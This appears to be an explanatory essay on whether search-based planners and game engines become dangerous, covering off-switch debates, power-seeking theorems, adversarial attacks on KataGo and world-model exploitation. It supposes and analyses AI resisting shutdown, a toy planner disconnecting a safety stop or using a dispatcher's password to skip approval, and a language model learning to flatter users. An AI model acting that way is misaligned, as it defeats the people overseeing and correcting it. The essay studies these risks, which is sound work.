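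Whether the robot should press the button depends on p, the chance that the human switches the robot off, and c, the penalty for pressing. If the coffee is worth 1, pressing is worth 1 − c and not pressing is worth 1 − p, so the robot should press whenever p is greater than c. Russell's problem includes no penalty for pressing, so any chance of being switched off is enough.

LeCun thought that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective. Adding such terms amounts to making c large, which would work for the coffee robot but not for the delivery company. Every valid plan for the company includes the disconnect action. Because a classical goal is all or nothing, an optimal planner will use that action even if the modeller gives it a cost of a million. Forbidding the action, which some planning languages allow, would leave no valid plan.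 LeCun also observed that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. The same is true of the planner, because no remaining step needs "dispatch enabled" once the truck is back in A.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution, since humans might retaliate or build other robots for protection. Russell answered that it is the best solution to the problem as he had defined it. Both were right, because they were discussing different models. Russell's model leaves out retaliation and protective robots, so they can't affect which policy is optimal for it, just as the police can't affect which plan the delivery planner chooses. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, later wrote in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and that the exchange might disorient newcomers.

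### What the power-seeking theorem covers

Turner had by then helped to turn the intuition into mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy chooses actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state s is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

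POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, E is the average over reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts.

Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward in the long run. It applies when the long-run outcomes that one choice leaves open include a copy of those that another choice leaves open, once the states are relabelled. Of all the ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of outcomes as the smaller one. Shutdown usually belongs to the smaller set, because it is a single state that the agent can't leave. Suppose an agent can end up either shut down or in any of three other states, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 distributed among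 the four. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible distributions, so the best policy avoids it in the other 18.

The theorem doesn't require a large or realistic model. In the original delivery problem, trucks can drive back and packages can come off again, so every one of the 225 states is reachable from every other. No action closes off anything permanently, and in the long run every state has the same power. The version with the stop is different. It has 380 reachable states:

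| Condition | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stop disconnected, trucks able to drive | 225 | 59% |
| Stop connected and not yet triggered | 45 | 12% |
| Trucks halted permanently | 110 | 29% |

If each state gets a different random reward, and an agent can stay forever in whichever state it prefers, in 59% of cases the best policy disconnects the stop and keeps the trucks running. Power-seeking in this technical sense therefore occurs even in a small closed model, but the agent gains only the continued use of two trucks, because the model contains nothing else to control.

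Turner and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their theorem. It covers only optimal policies, which even superhuman learned systems rarely achieve. It counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers usually try to choose good ones. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power in this sense would take power from others. This last limit matters most for takeover risk, because an agent can keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's.

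Later work extends the result to systems that are not optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies it to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related result by Turner and Tadepalli about "retargetable" decision-makers, whose objectives someone can replace with others, but cautions that such theorems describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about any fixed agent. A classical planner is about as retargetable as a program can be, since editing one line of the task file gives it a new goal. But when the goal is known, a search can determine whether it requires disconnecting the stop, without relying on a statistical tendency.

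### The missing ingredient

These small models lack what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a planning system has strategic awareness if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and would plan accordingly. Carlsmith treats strategic awareness as a matter of degree and as a separate condition from planning. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), restating the argument, links it to a further precondition, that some systems will be aware that they are AI systems.

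The delivery planner with the stop switch has almost none of this. Its model represents one consequence of one safety device, but it includes no police, no reason for the watch list and no one who might reconnect the stop. If someone replaced every name in the two files with a nonsense word, the planner would find an equivalent plan. A takeover is implausible because holding on to power means dealing with people who push back, and this model cannot represent them. The plan is still unsafe, because if the dispatcher follows it, somebody will disable a real safety device. A planner can therefore do a particular kind of harm without any strategic awareness if the modeller has written that harm into an action.

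Game engines model even less of the world. A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, represents only the board and the opponent's possible moves, and would learn almost nothing about the opponent as a person. The commenter contrasted it with GPT-4o, a language model that was trained on vast amounts of text and learned to flatter users because it earned their approval.

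### Checking the outputs

Narrow outputs and narrow knowledge are separate safeguards, and a system can have one without the other. The oracle that knew about the trip to Madrid would have broad knowledge but narrow outputs if it could answer only with a chess move. Adding the stop switch to the delivery problem made the planner's model slightly more dangerous, but its outputs are still easy to list. There are now 37 ground actions, including one called "disconnect stop". Anyone who reads the list will notice that action if the modeller gave it an accurate name.

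The list of ground actions gets longer as a company grows, but checking it need not take more work. The MIRI employee who proposed checking outputs in advance also thought that people might be able to verify them in groups. In PDDL, ground actions can be grouped by the definitions they come from. The enlarged company with 50 packages has 23,800 ground actions, but they all come from three definitions in the domain file, for driving, loading and unloading, which a reviewer can read in a minute.

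Checking actions one at a time does not reveal harmful combinations, such as two chemicals that are safe only when apart. The problem with the stop switch has about 3.5 trillion sequences of eight actions, far too many to inspect. But they all lead to the same 380 states, and a short program can check each state for any condition the company wants to avoid, such as both chemicals being in one depot. This covers every possible plan, as long as the facts of a state show the harm. The enlarged company has far too many states for this method to be practical, but a dispatcher can still check the one plan that the planner prints.

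### When people and computers enter the model

A model can have this many states without including any new kind of thing to control, since going from two packages to 50 only adds more packages. Other models cover riskier subjects, such as cyber security, which was one of the nine domains at the 2008 competition. LAMA scored 28 out of a possible 30 on it. So whether a model includes computers depends on the modeller's choice of subject, not on the mathematics of classical planning.

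A classical model can easily include people if it treats them like equipment. A delivery company might add drivers, with facts for where each one is and which truck each one can drive. People who make their own decisions are harder to include. Only the planner's own actions can change anything in a classical model, so it can't represent an operator who might press a button at any moment, as in Russell's problem. This is why the stop in the delivery example had to be an effect of loading a package.

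The planner's own hardware is even harder to include in the world model. The planner finishes its work before the first truck moves, and the plan still works if someone then switches off the computer. A fact such as "planning computer on" would matter only if the modeller made later actions depend on it. A company might do this if it ran the planner every few minutes to send drivers new orders.

A planner can start to undermine human control even if its model doesn't describe operators or hardware in detail. The model needs only a fact that represents some form of control and an action that changes this fact in the wrong way. Suppose the company requires a dispatcher's approval for every route and adds "route approved" to the preconditions of driving. Approval is then a landmark for every goal that involves moving a package. If asking the dispatcher is the only way to get approval, every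 plan for such a goal includes the request. But if asking takes two actions, and the model also includes a single action for logging in with the dispatcher's password, A* will use the password because that plan is shorter.

The definitions in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* suggest a simple check for whether a plan can tamper with human control. A fact is "unstable activating" if it is true at the start, some action needs it, some action can delete it and no action can restore it. "Dispatch enabled" is such a fact, and any plan that needs it must avoid whatever deletes it. A fact is "strictly activating" if it is true at the start and some action needs it, but no action can add or delete it. The road connections are strictly activating. If every fact that represents human control is too, no plan can tamper with that control inside the model. A modeller can confirm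 this by searching the domain file for effects that mention those facts.

Making "dispatch enabled" strictly activating would mean removing the stop from the description of loading. The model would then be wrong about package 2, and such errors can themselves cause harm. In this case, though, the planner would return one of its old seven-step plans, the stop would halt the trucks when a driver loaded package 2, and the police could inspect the package.

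## Does a stronger search make a planner dangerous?

The shortest solution to the delivery problem with the stop switch takes eight steps. A planner limited to seven steps reports failure and leaves the stop connected. If someone raises the limit to eight, the same program with the same two files returns a plan that disconnects the stop. More search made this planner more dangerous, so perhaps other planners are harmless only because they don't search far enough. Game engines are a good test of this idea because their search has become much stronger since the 1980s and is now superhuman.

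### How hard planning is in general

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives a mathematical reason to expect planners to stay weak. It proves that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast method for planning would also give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

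One half of the proof shows that planning needs only modest memory. A problem with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every state as the halfway point and check each half of the plan the same way. These checks nest only about n deep, so the program needs to store only about n states at once, although it may run for an extremely long time.

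The other half shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE. Bylander took an arbitrary computer with limited memory and described it as a STRIPS problem. Some facts record the symbol in each memory cell, others record what the machine is about to do, and three actions carry out each step of its program. The goal is for the machine to accept its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a planner that could solve every such problem quickly could also quickly predict the result of any such computation.

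The shortest plan for a small problem can be enormous. Suppose 60 facts serve as the digits of a binary counter, all initially off. For each digit, one action turns it on and turns every digit to its right off. That action applies only when the digit is off and every digit to its right is on. If the goal is to have every digit on, the only plan has 2⁶⁰ − 1 steps. A program that printed a billion steps per second would need more than 36 years to print it.

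Keeping the actions simple does not make planning much easier. Planning is still PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, recount a later proof that it remains so with two preconditions and one effect. Nobody knows the exact complexity when each action has only one precondition and one effect. For that case, Edelkamp and colleagues found that a problem with six facts never needs a plan of more than 39 steps, but confirming that limit took about two weeks on one processor core.

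These results concern the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. The delivery company's original actions all have at most two positive preconditions and two effects, so they fit Bylander's hard class, yet finding a plan is easy however many packages there are. Bylander also identified some restrictions that make planning easy, such as giving actions no preconditions. He thought this was the only easy case that means-ends analysis, the method behind GPS, could readily solve. But he judged that interesting domains need richer actions than his easy cases allow, and he expected progress to come from many special techniques for particular kinds of problem.

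The theorem therefore offers little protection against harmful plans, which can be very easy to find, as the eight-step plan with the stop switch is. It also applies to people as much as to machines. Bylander opened his paper by remarking that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. Yet people plan wars and found companies by solving the cases they face, often imperfectly, and a machine could do the same.

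### Yudkowsky's dial

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the strength of search in September 2021, in the written debate that later prompted Raemon's dialogue with Wentworth. Yudkowsky expected that, within about five years of building AI systems of roughly human ability, people would have systems that would destroy the world if someone cranked them up. When Ngo asked what cranking up meant, Yudkowsky answered, "Running it with larger bounds on the for loops, over more GPUs". A for loop repeats an instruction a set number of times, so a larger bound makes a search program examine more continuations.

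His example was MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that anyone with a copy can run at a greater search depth. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before, had no such setting. This was part of his reason for doubting that the first catastrophic system would look much like GPT-3. He thought it more likely to be something that could "get more dangerous when you turn up a dial on it". (Many later language models do have a dial of sorts, because their users can let them reason for longer before answering.)

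In the same conversation, Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a program with an outer search like AlphaZero's could prove theorems at a superhuman level without being agentic, so he was not claiming that depth is dangerous in every domain. A commenter on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argued that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be unsafe even at chess. It might collect computers to check for errors, armour its servers to prevent a shutdown, and drug its grandmaster opponent.

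If strength alone leads to this kind of behaviour, we might expect to see signs of it as engines improve. The programs Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero became strong in quite different ways.

### Deep Blue: fast search with a hand-tuned score

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997. It used minimax with alpha-beta pruning, which skips continuations that cannot affect the choice of move. In the earlier minimax example, one move allowed replies worth 5 and 6, and another allowed replies worth 3 and 9. Suppose the program evaluates the first move and finds that it is worth 5. Once it finds the reply worth 3 to the second move, it can reject that move without examining the reply worth 9, because the opponent can hold the move to 3 or less.

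Skipping one position saves little time, but the savings multiply at every level of the tree. If a program always examines the best moves first, alpha-beta lets it look about twice as far ahead as plain minimax in the same time. Chess programs therefore do a lot of work to estimate which moves are good before searching them.

The search has to stop somewhere, and the program must then score the position it has reached. Deep Blue added up values for about 8,000 patterns, which its builders had chosen and tuned. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar score in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a weighted sum of features such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Stockfish applied the sum only to quiet positions. If a capture or check was pending, it searched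 further to play it out, because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange gives a misleading total.

Deep Blue examined about 126 million positions per second on average during the match. Its predecessor Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, examined about 700,000. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so even with ideal pruning, searching one player's move further ahead multiplies the work by about six. Deep Blue's 180-fold speedup is therefore enough to search only about three such moves deeper.

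### AlphaZero: a search that a network guides

DeepMind's AlphaZero did not use the hand-tuned score or the special tricks for chess. Its programmers gave it the rules, and it learned the rest by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position s and produces a list P of probabilities, which estimate how promising each move is, and a number v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

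The program uses these estimates in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions through many short simulations. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves down the tree, using a formula to choose each one.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it to get P and v.
3. Go back up the path. For each move on it, add one to the visit count N and update Q, the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move.

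After a fixed number of simulations, which was 800 per move in training, the program plays a move with many visits, and in a match the one with the most. The formula that chooses moves inside the tree has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves that the search has barely examined. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it in this form:

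score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The factor c is 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very large. The search always follows the move with the highest score.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves and the search has made 100 visits from it, so √N(s) is 10 and c is about 1.255:

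| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 0.60 | 0.7 | 84 | 0.703 |
| Sacrifice | 0.50 | 0.3 | 16 | 0.721 |

The retreat has the better average and the higher rating from the network, but the search tries the sacrifice next because it has examined that move so little. If the sacrifice's average is still 0.50 after two more visits, the retreat has the higher score again. If the extra visits reveal a winning attack, the sacrifice's average rises and the search spends a growing share of its visits on it.

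Self-play supplies the training data. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that v is closer to the actual result and P is closer to the distribution of visits from the search. The search usually selects better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by learning to match it, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, generated on 5,000 specialised chips.

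In the 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to chess24, critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and that a fixed minute per move prevented it from managing its time. A larger match addressed most of these complaints. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* in December 2018 that AlphaZero had won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Each player had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

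AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about a ten-thousandth as many positions. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish outscored it only when given 30 times as much time. The number of positions examined is therefore a poor measure of a search's power. Choosing the right positions to examine can help more than a thousandfold increase in speed, so anyone who wanted to keep a planner weak would have to limit both its speed and how well it chooses.

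### MuZero: search inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what each move would do. MuZero's search has no access to the rules and relies on a world model that it learned. The model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- h turns recent observations, such as the board or the screen of a video game, into an internal state
- g takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward
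- f takes an internal state and predicts P and v, as AlphaZero's network does

MuZero runs h once, then searches with the same kind of simulation as AlphaZero, using g to move from state to state. The internal states don't have to resemble a board, because training only adjusts them to make the predicted rewards, values and moves accurate.

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best learning program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues then increased the finished program's search, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky later described. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as they raised its search time per move from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. In the Atari games, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned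 model was less accurate there. The longer search did not give the program any new kind of action in either case.

MuZero also helps to separate two safeguards that usually come together, a hand-written world model and a narrow domain. People wrote the world models of the delivery planner and AlphaZero, but MuZero learned its own, and its internal states are hard to read. If a hand-written model were what made game engines harmless, MuZero should have been less safe than AlphaZero. There is no sign that it was, and its observations and actions were still limited to a single game.

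Neither a longer search nor a serious error in the learned model could let MuZero play an illegal move. MuZero does not check legality inside its search tree, so it can explore continuations that the rules forbid. But at the root, where it chooses the move to play, the program removes every illegal option.

### What changed outside the board

Engines have kept improving since then. The Stockfish team released version 18 in January 2026 and describes it as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. On the best machines, it can search more than 500 million positions per second. It still uses a descendant of the alpha-beta method, but a trained network now scores the positions. Version 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess. A 44-point lead means an expected score of about 56%.

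| Program | How it scores positions | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought (1988) | Hand-tuned patterns | About 700,000 |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Hand-tuned patterns | About 126 million |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Network trained by self-play | About 60,000 |
| MuZero (2019) | Network trained by self-play, inside a learned model | About 8,000 |
| Stockfish 18 (2026) | Network trained on engine evaluations | Over 500 million |

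Over nearly four decades, the main changes outside the game have been in how people use engines. Players now prepare with them, and some have cheated with them. The engines still take in a position and return a move. Stockfish 19 handles invalid input more strictly than earlier versions did. If it receives an invalid position or command, it prints an error message and immediately shuts itself down, whereas Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would resist being turned off.

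Depth has made no difference here because a deeper search only reaches more of the positions that legal moves can produce, and legal moves produce nothing but positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. Examining them all at 500 million per second would take about 6 × 10³⁰ years. An engine that finished would play perfectly, but it still could not drug a grandmaster, because chess positions do not include people or drugs. It would probably not win every game either, since most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play.

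The original delivery planner has already reached this limit. It can examine all 225 states and return a plan that is provably as short as possible, so no optimizer could do better within its domain. With a million times as much hardware, it would return a plan of the same length. The commenter's optimizer, which guards its servers and attacks its opponent, needs a model that includes servers and opponents as well as a lot of computing power. Some arguments about "arbitrarily powerful" systems go wrong because they increase the power of the search and also implicitly expand what its model covers.

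Shogi has about 10⁷¹ positions, 10²⁴ times as many as chess, yet AlphaZero was just as harmless playing shogi as playing chess. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with showing that a game program could be general as well as strong, which is true of the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that plays shogi can't play chess, so each copy is about as narrow as Deep Blue.

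Game engines are strong evidence that powerful search is not enough to make a system dangerous. They are much weaker evidence about what powerful search would do in a broader domain, because they vary in search strength but only search over moves in a game. Yudkowsky was worried about general systems, and chess games can't settle whether he was right about those. The stop switch example shows how the strength of a search could matter. Once a model includes a harmful plan, a deeper search may find it when a shallower one would not, and a limit on depth protects people only until somebody raises the limit or buys a faster computer.

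### The attacks on KataGo

A program with superhuman strength can also make terrible mistakes. KataGo, a leading Go program, combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against KataGo, which stayed fixed, and used KataGo's network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

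The adversarial program beat KataGo with a trick rather than by playing good Go. It lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a rough circle, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the group. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn the trick and use it to beat such programs consistently, without a computer's help.

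Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. Giving KataGo much more search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Adam Gleave and others tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with new versions of the same circular attack.

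KataGo's rating is an average over ordinary games, which rarely include the positions that the attacker creates. A system with such blind spots is not the flawless optimizer assumed in some arguments about takeover risk, so people might be able to outwit it even if it were much stronger than they are on average. But it would also be a bad system to put in charge of anything important, since an enemy could steer it into a disaster that its search had missed.

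More search is an unreliable fix because the search uses the network to choose which moves to examine and to score the results. If the network misevaluates the circular group in the same way at every position, thousands of simulations can repeat the error. The delivery planner avoids this problem because it can check every state. It won't miss a better plan, so if its plan goes badly wrong, the mistake is almost certainly in the domain file or the task file.

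## What happens when a planner's world model is wrong?

Suppose the modeller leaves half a line out of the delivery company's domain file, so that driving puts a truck in the city it drives to but doesn't remove it from the city it left. For the original problem, without the stop switch, A* might return the six-step plan that solves the problem when the heuristic ignores deletes. In that plan, truck 1 drives from A to B and then from A to C, and the model then places it in all three cities at once. The plan is valid under the domain model, so a plan validator that reads the same file will accept it. The seven-step plans that work in reality are also valid, but an optimal planner will return a six-step plan because it is shorter. Every six-step plan depends on the mistake, so no driver can follow the plan it returns.

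Model exploitation happens when a planner selects a plan that scores well only because its world model is wrong. This does not require cunning. The planner searches for the shortest plan and cannot distinguish errors in the model from facts, so if an error makes an impossible plan the shortest, the planner selects it.

### The optimizer's curse

A search can go wrong in the same way when a model has no glaring mistake but is slightly inaccurate about everything. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors in each estimate average zero, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first.

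Suppose that every plan is truly worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan then appears to be worth this much on average:

| Plans compared | Apparent value of the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0 |

More search over a flawed model produces more overconfidence, though the effect grows slowly. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the chosen plan's average overestimate is never negative, whatever the true values are. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher than the best plan's. So its overestimate is at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero.

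The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1 instead of all being equal, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, corrected in Smith and Winkler (2007).) Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every plan crosses the same bridge and the model is wrong about the bridge, all the estimates shift together and their order stays the same. Plans in one domain usually share many actions, so a million plans are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent estimates.

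All the plans in the table are equally good, so the planner loses nothing whichever one it chooses. The curse does more damage when a model is much less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose that a familiar plan is worth 1 and the model predicts this exactly, while unfamiliar plans are worth 0 and the model's estimates for them have the same error as before. With one unfamiliar plan to consider, the planner wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With ten, it chooses an unfamiliar plan 82% of the time, and with a thousand it almost always does, so more search makes the choice itself worse.

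Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior, an expectation formed before the analysis. If true values vary around 0 as much as the errors do, the right correction is to halve every estimate. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities, which for a planner means knowing how wrong the model is about plans that nobody has tried.

Errors also build up over long plans, because the model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions. If a model has an independent 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, it has only a 37% chance of getting all of a 100-step plan right. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) compares three learned models on a robot arm that was not in their training data, using a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When the models predicted seven steps ahead instead of one, the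 best model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and the worst model's fell from 0.45 to −4.9.

### An agent that cheated in its own simulation

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with a learned model. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, scoring one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the network's simulation of the game before testing it in the real one.

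In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had also given the controller access to the network's internal state, which they compared to letting a player read the game engine's memory.

Their remedy was to make the simulation more random by raising a setting called temperature:

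| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controller with the nearly perfect simulated score had learned nothing useful. At that temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Extra randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

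### Why MuZero misjudges unfamiliar policies

MuZero also searches inside a learned model, yet it plays at a superhuman level. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines how accurate that model is. The researchers trained dozens of copies of MuZero on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned.

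The model was very accurate over short sequences, but its errors grew with length, even for the actions that MuZero would choose. He and colleagues then ranked every sequence of four or eight actions by how likely MuZero was to play it. The model's errors were larger for less likely sequences. MuZero learns its model from its own games, so it has little data on anything it rarely does. In the pole and landing tasks, early versions of the model even failed to predict that the better policies MuZero learned later were good. A deeper search in an early model would therefore not have helped to find those policies.

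MuZero's search normally favours moves that its network already rates as promising. When He and colleagues removed this preference and used random continuations to score positions, the search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. The network's ratings therefore not only save time but also keep the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate, though this makes it harder to find anything very different. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to programs that learn their models in other ways.

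### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Many recent robot planners use latent world models, which predict compressed descriptions of future camera images. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, DINO-WM, in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their planner calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted result, then adjusts the actions to bring that result closer to the goal. In a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal fell steadily while the true distance did not. With the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences instead, there was almost no gap between the predicted and true distances.

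Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that the cross-entropy method can fail as well. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples 300 more like those, and repeats this 30 times. They carried out the current plan after every round on 148 problems in a task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door into another room. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. The search found a working plan for 122 of the problems in at least one round, but the plan it had after 30 rounds failed on 64 of those.

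The two results are compatible, because Tian and colleagues also found no such failures in the maze task. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Smith and Winkler's point about options of similar value helps explain why the damage comes late in the search. Early on, the candidates differ a lot in quality, and in round 10 about 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates was real. By round 20 only 44% was real, so the search was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

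Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. The model therefore predicted too little movement for each action, and the search selected actions that were too large. The model's score on the usual test of prediction accuracy was normal. A missing effect in a PDDL file is easier to find because people can read the definition.

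### Remedies and what they cost

The experiments on Wall allow a fairly direct comparison of several remedies:

| Method | Success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% | |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% | Lower success on two other tasks |
| Stop the search early | 56% | Trial runs to find the right moment |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% | Training and running all five |
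| Check each plan against its own predictions | 76% | A small extra network |
| Correct the training data and retrain | 82% | Finding the mistake first |
| Replan once after acting | 88% | Acting on a plan that may be bad |

The ensemble of five models relies on separately trained models disagreeing where they lack good data, but they can still agree on an error that comes from data they all share. The check in the fifth row is Tian and colleagues' own method. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total action needed to get from one to the other, and the search penalises plans whose actions differ from that estimate. The check did not significantly improve the six planners that rarely lost a solution.

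Training a world model on more data does not always make its planner more successful. Agrawal and colleagues retrained the world model DINO-WM on their planner's own plans, using a simulator to supply the true results, but success on the Wall task stayed at 80%. They then trained it on recorded examples with small changes chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. This raised success to 96% on Wall and from 68% to 98% on a maze task.

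Another common remedy is to predict only a few steps ahead, so that errors have less time to build up, but the planner then misses benefits that come later. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors, and let the planner look five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was 20 steps away. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp an object, and a short prediction can end before that move brings any benefit. With the learned model and distant goals, planning without feedback succeeded in 23% of attempts. Replanning raised this to 30%, predictions that reached as far as the goal raised it to 47%, and nearby subgoals from an expert raised it to 76%.

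A designer can also keep the search close to behaviour the model has seen. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent practised only inside its world model, and the training penalised it for moving too far from a policy that imitated the recordings. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model's predictions on ordinary recordings, without the extra examples of success, so that the model would not predict success too readily. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games, compared with 11% for the best imitation-only agent in the main comparison, but found diamonds in only 0.7%.

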